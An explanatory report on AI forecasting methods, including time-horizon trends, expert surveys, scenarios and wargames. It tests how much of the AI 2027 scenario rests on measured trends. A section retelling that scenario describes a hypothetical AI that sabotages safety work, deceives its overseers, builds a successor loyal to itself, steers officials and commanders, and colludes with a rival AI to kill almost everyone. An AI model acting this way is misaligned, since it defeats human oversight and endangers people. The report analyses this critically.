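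METR also records the length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. In May 2026 that was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If this figure also doubles every seven months, models will reach eight-hour tasks after

7 × log₂(8 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 9.6 months

or early in 2027.

The calculation assumes that growth will continue at the same pace and that the measured tasks resemble the work of interest. The first assumption is easy to check by seeing whether the next few measurements fall near the curve. The second is harder to check because, as Sarma and colleagues warn, developers tend to optimise for popular tests, so scores can rise faster than the underlying ability.

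A trend can show how fast machine analysis is improving, which bears on the first premise of the erosion argument. Nobody has measured human influence over several years, so there is no trend to show whether presidents defer to that analysis. An army that planted errors among its software's recommendations every year, and recorded how many its reviewers caught, would have data it could project forward.

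### Asking experts and crowds

An expert or crowd forecast begins with a question that will have a definite answer. The organisers collect probabilities from many people, combine them (often by taking the median) and score them once the answer is known. They assume that whatever made people accurate before will help them with the new question. One failed forecast proves little, since events with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five. A long record is better evidence, because readers can check whether about 70 percent of the events to which a forecaster gave a 70 percent chance happened.

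Nobody has a record like that for predicting when AGI will arrive, and the forecasts differ widely. The table includes forecasts from users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, and from "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
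| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus users, 2020 | AGI, with a fairly low bar | About 2070 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | The same | About 2033 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

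Forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. In 2023 the same researchers forecast that full automation of labour would come 69 years after machines could outperform people at every task, partly because full automation also requires the economy to adopt the machines. Rewording a question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

The 2050 median is also less definite than it looks. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The forecast dates assume that this happens, and even then they range from a 25 percent chance by 2039 to a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying the 80 percent by the median's 50 percent chance gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues,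 2025), which reports the panel's first results, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A ministry that knew which expert to trust would therefore still face much of the uncertainty.

The experts also disagreed about narrower questions. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts saw at least an 81 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter saw at most a 30 percent chance.

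The panel seems to have underestimated progress on METR's measure. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, the record at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days later, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks in 2030, about three years later than the trend implies.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that the general shift towards earlier dates is informative, but that readers should not rely heavily on any particular year. Single teams or individuals built the most influential forecasting models, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results. Tests of AI ability often stop being useful within two years, because the best models all score near the top. Companies have sometimes funded the tests that measured their own products. Forecasts can also change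 what they predict. The chip industry treated Moore's law, originally an observation about how fast chips improved, as a schedule to keep. Similarly, a forecast that a rival will have AGI by 2030 may lead a government to automate sooner.

The review recommends independent attempts to find faults in the models, a constant supply of new tests, and forecasts of what would happen under different policies. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance doesn't tell a minister whether a particular decision would change that chance. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft. The researchers who checked it had months to do so, more time than most military staffs will have, and they found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and citations of papers that did not exist.

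### Planning for several futures

Scenario planning explores futures that are possible but not necessarily likely, without assigning them probabilities. Analysts start from a decision that an organisation faces and list the forces that could affect it. They often pick the two most uncertain forces and combine them to get four futures. They write a story for each future and ask how the organisation's plans would do in it. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the usual standards: each story should be possible, consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to conventional expectations, and the stories should differ from one another.

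The ministry's two uncertainties might be whether the president has sources of information independent of the software and whether the rival keeps human review. The ministry could then test its plan for the two leaders to stop an accidental clash by telephone. The call works well if the president knows what happened and the rival can still halt its forces. It may fail if the rival's machines are programmed to keep attacking unless someone contacts them, and it could do harm if the president confidently repeats a machine's mistake.

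The method grew out of nuclear strategy. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, borrowed the word "scenario" from film-making for his accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold. Kahn and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causes and decision points. Kahn also described a ladder of 44 steps from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war, similar to the one in Payne's games.

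The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In 1972 its planners described one set of scenarios in which producer countries restricted oil supplies and another in which growth continued without a crisis. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought through a disruption. People remember this example because it worked, and nobody has counted the companies that prepared for futures that never came. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence on whether scenario planning reduces bias is mixed.

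A scenario describes what could happen, so one that doesn't come true isn't wrong, but a set of scenarios fails if what happens resembles none of them. Abdelwahed and colleagues tested a program that writes scenarios. They gave it six countries as they stood in January 2021 and let it string together up to five events. Its scenarios put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that had gone to war by January 2026. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three about 2 percent of the time. However, the researchers built the program after the wars, so they could have chosen the countries and events with the results in mind.

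Scenario planning is good at exposing plans for human control that work only if the president has time or reliable information. It does not show how often the president will have either. In a pilot project, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to address that kind of limitation by combining scenarios with crowd forecasts. Its three scenarios, including one in which globalization breaks down, covered the AI industry and tensions between the United States and China, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*.

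### Writing one story

A narrative forecast describes one future. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from the present and writes his best guess for the next year, then treats that guess as if it had happened and continues to the year after. He used this method in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and reviewed the results in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

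The essay did well on the technology. It predicted large training budgets, models that write notes to themselves before answering, teams of AI agents that check one another's work, and the spread of AI assistants. It also predicted the American fight with China over chips, but placed it two years too late. Kokotajlo expected new chip factories too early. He was also wrong about politics, predicting that AI propaganda would split the internet until liberals and conservatives used separate technologies. He thinks he basically missed on this, though he is unsure how much AI influences opinion unnoticed.

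This record gives the ministry more reason to trust such a story on what models will be able to do than on how institutions will respond, and human influence over war depends on both. But the record covers only one essay, which its author and a sympathetic interviewer graded. Kokotajlo says some of his predictions were not quantitative enough to judge properly.

Each year in such a story depends on the earlier ones, so one bad guess can make much of what follows wrong. Kokotajlo acknowledges that a complete story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims. He defends writing one because working out the details makes the author notice gaps. Writing out the steps may show that a future that sounded reasonable in the abstract is implausible, or that each step towards an absurd-sounding one is sensible.

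### Putting people in roles

In a tabletop exercise, such as a wargame, people play officials, generals or company heads. They hear about a situation and decide what to do, and a referee tells them what happens next. The organisers assume everything in the rules, including how fast AI improves, what each team knows and which actions can succeed. The findings would be less credible if new players, or real officials in a similar position, produced different results.

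Exercises can show more about human influence than the other four methods, because organisers can rerun a crisis with a different president or different software advice, though few have done so.

Exercises on advanced AI have mostly dealt with policy and races between developers. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Two advisers who seem to disagree about China may therefore actually be disagreeing about what AGI means.

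In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, teams act as governments and technology companies during the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years. Races between teams made the simulated world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The facilitators also observed rapid, transformative change in AI. That result is less informative than the agreements, which the players chose to make, because the designers had decided in advance which advances were possible and what teams had to do to achieve them.

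Designers base a game's rules on published forecasts, advice and their own judgement. They also need the game to end by late afternoon and give every player something to do, which favours fast progress and frequent crises. That may be why Hoover's naval standoff game included a malfunction, since the players would have learned much less without one.

A designer's beliefs can shape the rules of an exercise, which becomes a problem when writers use exercises as evidence for scenarios. *AI 2027*, for example, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Suppose a designer believes that any country that pauses for three months will fall hopelessly behind, and writes this into the rules. The players race, and a scenario writer then reports that people race in exercises. The exercise has shown only that people race when they think a pause would leave them hopelessly behind. Running it again with a rule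 that a pause sets a country back only slightly would show how much the result depended on the designer's belief.

### Why detail persuades

People judge a forecast more probable than they should when it tells a story. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment in which they asked professional forecasters at a 1982 congress about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability of both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave a higher figure, which can't be right because every future with both events also includes the suspension of relations.

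In their best-known problem, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination as a student. About 85 percent of the people they asked thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

The invasion of Poland supplies a reason for the break in relations, which makes the break easier to imagine, and people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it. But each added detail is another thing that could turn out false. Films make scenarios even easier to picture than reports do. The short film *Artificial Escalation* shows officers who stay involved in decisions but defer to a machine. A commentary on it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) describes people who hand over control while believing they still have it, and calls this the most realistic way to lose control.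 This claim is close to the second premise of the erosion argument and may be correct, but the evidence for it has to come from real staffs and experiments.

### Five likely steps

Consider a story about Taiwan in five steps:

1. By 2029, AI models can write in minutes an intelligence estimate that would take an analyst a week.
2. American headquarters use them for most of their estimates.
3. During a Chinese blockade, a model mistakes a missile exercise for preparations to attack, and the staff pass its estimate on.
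4. The president believes the estimate and orders strikes on the launchers.
5. China responds with a nuclear weapon.

Suppose each step is 80 percent likely if the ones before it have happened. The probability of the whole story is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So a reader could accept every step as likely and should still expect the story not to happen. A story with ten such steps would have a probability of about 11 percent. (Any sensible figure for the last step would be far below 80 percent, so this story is much less likely than one in three.)

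The probability of each step in a scenario depends on whether the earlier steps have happened. A president is very unlikely to strike Chinese launchers on an ordinary day, but much more likely to do so after reading that they are about to fire. Multiplying the ordinary-day probabilities would make the scenario look far less likely than it is.

Defenders of scenarios can fairly reply to this arithmetic that an outcome can come about in several ways. China might also use a nuclear weapon because its invasion was failing or because of an accident. If the story above has a probability of 33 percent, two other routes have 10 and 5 percent, and no more than one of the three can happen, together they give the outcome a probability of 48 percent. The probability of one story is therefore only a minimum for the probability of the outcome. Showing that *AI 2027* is unlikely to come true in detail does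 not show that people will keep control.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports on three workshops held in 2024, in which 36 experts considered imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and the experts estimated the chance of moving from each level of violence to the next. The levels ranged from 100 more deaths, through a nuclear alert, to nuclear attacks on American soil. The experts could also add routes that skipped levels. For example, if a crisis has a 20 percent chance of causing a nuclear alert, and an alert has a 10 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of nuclear use by that route is 2 percent. A further 1 percent chance of nuclear use without an alert raises the total to 3 percent.

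The experts disagreed to what the study calls an extraordinary degree. They differed over the most likely routes, how much the first incident mattered and, somewhat less, whether anyone could control escalation after the first nuclear use. The study cites an even wider spread from March 2022, when eight forecasters with excellent records gave estimates from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion for the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month.

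Such numbers can still influence leaders. Bob Woodward reports that in autumn 2022 American intelligence put the chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Fear of such an attack apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Software that produced a similar estimate could influence a strategic decision without recommending anything.

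Listing more routes can also lead people to overestimate how likely they are. Philip Tetlock, who followed experts' political forecasts for about two decades, reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) on exercises in which experts worked through scenarios for Canada, including the secession of Quebec. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to many of the futures they had imagined. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures, which should have added up to 100 percent, came to much more. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts who drew on many ideas, although they were usually the better forecasters.

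Tetlock's result means that a team that describes six ways leaders could lose control will probably overestimate the total probability of losing it. The best protection is to put as much effort into describing ways leaders could keep control, such as staff catching a false estimate or a president waiting for a second source, and then to make all the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

### Forecasts about military control

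Few public forecast questions concern military delegation or nuclear command, and most of those are about formal authority or equipment. Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions* (2021) asked whether the review would reserve decisions on nuclear use to humans. Its 41 forecasters put the probability at 78 percent, and the review did so in October 2022. Metaculus users have also given a 95 percent chance that the American president will still have unrestricted authority to use nuclear weapons by 2030.

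Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked professional forecasters how likely it was that neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, would become an essential part of nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would know by 2038. The median forecast that both would happen was 20 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. One forecaster gave American adoption a 60 percent chance and, if it happened, a 35 percent chance of becoming public, or 21 percent combined. For China, the same forecaster's estimates were 70 and 15 percent, or about 11 percent combined. The forecaster thought China more likely to adopt the technology, but its combined figure was lower because they expected it to be better at keeping secrets.

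Other forecasts cover related events. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, cites a Metaculus question on whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025, which resolved as "no". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. The strike on the school in Minab killed far more than 50 people after software recommended the target, but the target had been mislabeled years earlier, so whether the strike would count depends on what "AI-driven" means.

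None of these questions is about whether a leader's judgement would have changed the outcome. That is hard to turn into a forecasting question because the answer depends on something that did not happen. Forecasters could instead predict events that would provide evidence, such as whether any government will publish by 2030 the share of planted errors that its target reviewers catch, or whether an official inquiry will find that a leader ordered an attack because of an AI-written estimate.

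### A test for each step

A reader can test any scenario by taking its steps one at a time and asking whether each is a measured trend, an expert judgement, the result of an exercise, or an assumption. (Experiments can count with exercises.) The Taiwan story comes out like this:

| Step | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models write a week's estimate in minutes | Measured trend | METR measures software tasks, not intelligence work |
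| 2. Headquarters use them for most estimates | Expert judgement | Nobody publishes the share of estimates that AI writes |
| 3. The staff pass on a false estimate | Result of experiments | The people tested were mostly not intelligence staff |
| 4. The president believes it and strikes | Assumption | The president may have other sources or decide to wait |
| 5. China uses a nuclear weapon | Expert judgement | Experts disagree enormously |

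Readers should trust a trend less the further it is extrapolated, and an expert's judgement less when other experts disagree widely. They should check whether the result of an exercise came from the players' decisions or from the rules, and whether a scenario's ending depends on a particular assumption, even a reasonable one.

The Taiwan scenario depends on step 4, the only step at which the president could lose influence over a strategic decision. An exercise could supply some of the missing evidence if organisers gave experienced officials the same false estimate, let half of them consult an independent source, and counted how many in each group ordered the strike.

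## How much of the AI 2027 scenario rests on measured trends

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is far longer than the five-step story about Taiwan, but readers can test it in the same way. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it races a Chinese rival to build AI that can do AI research. In the darker of its two endings, people lose control of both countries. Vice President JD Vance referred to the scenario in a May 2025 interview, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report that relays The Guardian.

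### How people lose control in the story

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a system by March 2027 that programs better than any person. The company runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best programmers at 30 times human speed. Its methods improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is just one part of research. But people already need several days to check what the system does in one.

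By September in the scenario, 300,000 copies of a successor model are making a year's worth of progress in methods every week. Researchers find circumstantial evidence that the successor is secretly sabotaging AI safety work. The Chinese rival, which stole an earlier model in February, is two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials hears the case for switching the system off, then votes 6 to 4 to keep using it inside the company.

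The system then designs a replacement that is secretly loyal to it. In December, cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress get access to the replacement, and almost all of them use it for hours every day. In mid-2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations". It persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they put aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The two systems then make a deal, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

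Officials keep formal authority for most of the AI 2027 scenario. But by 2028 they have almost no influence, because the AI system controls what they learn and steers them towards its goals.

### What supports each step

| Step | Date in the story | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over coding, then research | March to September 2027 | Measured trend up to 2026, expert judgement after that | Assumes that AI will greatly speed up its own development |
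| China is two months behind | August to October 2027 | Expert judgement | Depends on the theft of a model |
| The AI deceives its overseers | September 2027 | Expert judgement and some experiments | Researchers disagree about what goals AI will develop |
| The committee votes 6 to 4 to continue | October 2027 | Assumption, informed by exercises | The authors also wrote an ending with the opposite choice |
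| Officials consult the AI for hours a day | December 2027 | Assumption | Nobody has measured a trend |
| Authorities almost always accept its advice | Mid-2028 | Assumption | Nobody has measured a trend |
| Commanders take humans out of the loop | 2028 | Assumption | Depends on commanders believing the AI about China |

AI 2027 has supplements on when AI will automate coding, how fast it will improve afterwards, what goals it may have and how well companies can guard their models. It has no supplement on how presidents, committees or commanders treat advice. It also does not report how often the players in its tabletop exercises chose to continue.

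AI 2027 acknowledges that it relies less on measured trends as it goes on. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, methods and test scores. From 2027, the scenario has AI changing the speed of AI research itself, and events could plausibly move up to five times slower or faster than it describes. By October 2027, the scenario rests on guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than the best people in most fields, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

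The erosion argument is about the steps that involve leaders. The committee continues partly because China is so close behind, which fits the premise that rivalry stops states from slowing down. But a month later, China is three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop while it is winning, and he agrees. Rivalry no longer forces anyone to continue at that point, since the rival wants to stop. The short version of AI 2027 suggests that the company leaders and defence officials who decide have another motive, because they would lose a lot of power by slowing down. This is believable, but other leaders might well take the treaty.

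An approval rate such as "almost always accept" proves little by itself, as the two officers who each approved 98 strikes showed. In *AI 2027*, officials lose influence because the system slants its advice and hides the evidence against itself. The erosion argument doesn't depend on deception, since people can also defer to a system that makes mistakes without deceiving them. It could therefore hold even if the scenario is wrong about the goals that AI will develop.

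AI 2027 says its account of deference would still make sense if the system were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. AI has already outdone champion debaters in text conversations, so this is a modest requirement. The scenario makes a bigger assumption when it has nearly every senior official rely on the same system, which leaves few advisers with a separate source. The Pentagon moved away from relying on one system in 2026, when it replaced Claude with models from several companies.

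### Coding time horizon

The first half of the AI 2027 scenario rests on the trend in METR's coding time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed a scale that would outlast any single test, so it combined three sets of tasks, ranging from ones that take a person a second to ones meant to take a full workday.

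If a model completes 80 percent of the tasks that take an expert one hour and 50 percent of those that take five hours, its time horizon is one hour at 80 percent reliability and five hours at 50 percent. These times are how long the expert needs, and the model itself may work for only a few minutes. METR's tasks are well defined and come with a way of checking the answer, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do every five-hour job.

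By the time the scenario came out, the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every four months, down from every seven. *METR Time Horizons*, an article about METR's 2026 revision, reports that the new estimates confirm the faster pace. *AI 2027* assumed that the doublings would come faster still, so that by March 2027 models could complete tasks that take a person years, with 80 percent reliability.

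A steady trend comes nowhere near that. If the May 2026 figure of 3.1 hours doubles every four months, the figure for March 2027 will be

3.1 × 2^(10 ÷ 4) ≈ 17.5 hours

or a little over two working days. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours by then would take more than nine doublings in ten months. The forecast for 2027 therefore owes much more to the expected acceleration than to the measured trend.

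A small acceleration can make an enormous difference. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before:

| Months from the start | Growth if every doubling takes 4 months | Growth if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times | About 10 times |
| 24 | 64 times | About 415 times |
| 36 | 512 times | About 3.8 million times |
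| 40 | 1,024 times | Unlimited |

The last figure is unlimited because the series 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. A noisy measurement could hardly distinguish the two curves after a year, but after three years their predictions are very far apart. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate, which leads to vastly different predictions. They add that it is unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

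### The grading of February 2026

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), published by the group behind the scenario, estimates that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace and judges most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
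| Coding time horizon at 80% reliability | A typical curve from the authors' model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Speed-up of research from AI | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Well behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

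AI 2027 first published a time horizon graph that contained an error. Actual progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but it matched the corrected model almost exactly. Readers who relied on the original graph would have wrongly concluded that AI was progressing much more slowly than predicted.

The overall 65 percent also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep it from dominating, and got between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The newsletter Second Thoughts objects that the 65 percent mainly reflects measures such as test scores and data centres, whereas the speed-up of research, on which the rest of the scenario depends, stood at only 17 percent of the prediction. The group pointed out in reply that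 the revenue of AI companies later rose above the prediction. Revenue is decent evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure the speed of research.

The authors use the 65 percent to redate the story. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to exceeding people at everything during 2027, which runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those points come at

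21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or July 2029

Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The choice of average matters about as much. At 58 percent the period would run from April 2028 to January 2030, and at 84 percent from May 2027 to July 2028.

Stretching the calendar makes sense for something that grows steadily, such as computing power, but not for a vote. The committee meets in October 2027, 30 months after publication. Dividing those 30 months by 0.65 moves the meeting to about February 2029, a few weeks after a new American president takes office. The new administration might appoint different members, and everybody would have 16 more months to think about the problem.

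None of the categories in the grading measures how much officials or armed forces rely on AI, partly because the scenario's chapters on 2025 say almost nothing about government. In the scenario, the Pentagon begins to expand its contracts with OpenBrain only in late 2026, and bureaucracy slows it down. In reality, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, as FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) notes, and US forces were using Anthropic's model in a war seven months later. Military use of AI is therefore ahead of the scenario. But the scenario's later steps require officials to defer to AI as well as use it, and its only two indicators of deference, hours of use and how often officials accept advice, are rough. A government could record both, but it would also need to find out how often officials accept wrong advice.

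### What changed during 2026

The authors' forecasts moved both earlier and later by years. They had presented 2027 as their single most likely year for AGI, never as a safe bet, and their median dates were somewhat later. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland accepts, as Kokotajlo does, that so much detail makes the scenario less likely to come true.

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. By April their forecasts had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The dates moved partly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed, and partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6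 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years to one.

In August they moved away from time horizons and gave most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

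5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

or until about May 2028. This looks like a trend, but much of it is judgement. The growth rate came from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which Kokotajlo slowed down partly out of deference to researchers he respects. The same update put reality at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

The biggest change came in November, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that they found the test scores of the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as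 productive as they would be without AI, though people still directed the research.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above normal, and METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI, so 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. That is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 percent. Everyone in the group now expects that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

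In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated from its models' ratings that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate Anthropic's series on how far AI has automated the company's research tasks and arrive at a fully automated researcher in late 2027.

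The scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up research was its least accurate in February, but by November the actual speed-up had exceeded it. AI improved a great deal in between, but the early measurements were also poor. In METR's first trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) later estimated that some of the same people finished tasks 18 percent faster with newer tools, with a range from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. It warned that the true gain could be much higher, because the sample was missing some of the developers and tasks that AI helped most. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic implies that researchers were more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues disagree.

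Outsiders can check little of the November evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but said publishing the details might give other companies "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Even so, researchers with inside access have now measured an acceleration that was only a forecast in 2025, so the scenario's first step is much better supported than it was when AI 2027 was published.

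### Governments and rivals in 2026

In AI 2027, the US government largely leaves OpenBrain alone, except on security, until a leak in October 2027. The real government intervened sooner, on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A government that will hold back one of its leading companies during a race with China will not necessarily continue at full speed. But President Trump also rejected the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive called for in September, so the evidence from 2026 on how leaders behave is mixed.

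FutureSearch, whose forecasters contributed to AI 2027's original timelines, sees an "unnerving" number of parallels between the scenario and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Some are looser than they seem. In the scenario, officials plan to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to take computing power from other AI companies and give it to the leading one. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use. Both cases involve the same law and an anxious government, but a reader who looks for resemblances in such a long story will find some by chance. FutureSearch partly concedes this when it says a story is hard to grade.

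China has played a much smaller part than in the scenario, where Beijing begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and pools it around one company. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues judged that this had not happened, although they thought the scenario was about right to put China six months behind. The scenario narrows that gap to two months by the time of the committee's meeting, but this depends on China stealing a model and putting it to use, which no measured trend supports.

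The leading American companies are within about two months of one another, compared with three to nine months in the story. A company's leaders could therefore fear losing their lead, as the committee does, even if China were far behind. The American government could remove that pressure by law because it can make every American company slow down at once, but it would need China's agreement to slow a Chinese company.

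### Objections to the timeline models

Critics have attacked METR's time horizon measure from the start. In 2025, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care METR took over its tasks but thought the graph rested on a flawed premise, partly because it rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. He ridiculed the forecast that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy mental tasks of more than an hour. Models have since matched or beaten the trend on METR's own tasks, contrary to the suspicion that it would soon break, but those results don't resolve his doubt about messy work.

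Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports that doubt with newer evidence. Using data on how OpenAI's staff use AI, he finds that the length of real tasks AI completes with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario or METR's trend would predict. He thinks the gap is widening. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also finds that models do worse on companies' ordinary internal tasks, but it estimates the difference at a factor of two or three and finds no sign that the difference is growing rapidly. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it estimates time horizons about 20 times longer than METR's.

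If those estimates are right, a model with a three-hour horizon on METR's tasks might manage 60 hours of easily checked work but little more than an hour of a company's everyday work. Much of AI research is easily checked, because a researcher can run a program and see whether it works. A cabinet's assessment of a rival's intentions is among the hardest kinds of work to check. AI could therefore keep to the scenario's dates for research while remaining much less reliable on war, and officials could still trust it on war despite that.

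Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by HotNews.ro, expects the "enormous inertia" of the real world to delay social change. This objection is weaker for the scenario's steps inside an AI company than for those inside governments, because a company can adopt its new model overnight. The Pentagon wants the newest models in service within 30 days but took seven months to replace one.

Some people who take the November evidence seriously do not accept the new dates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He also observes that much of the evidence had been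 available for months, so forecasts may have changed suddenly partly because forecasters were slow to react.

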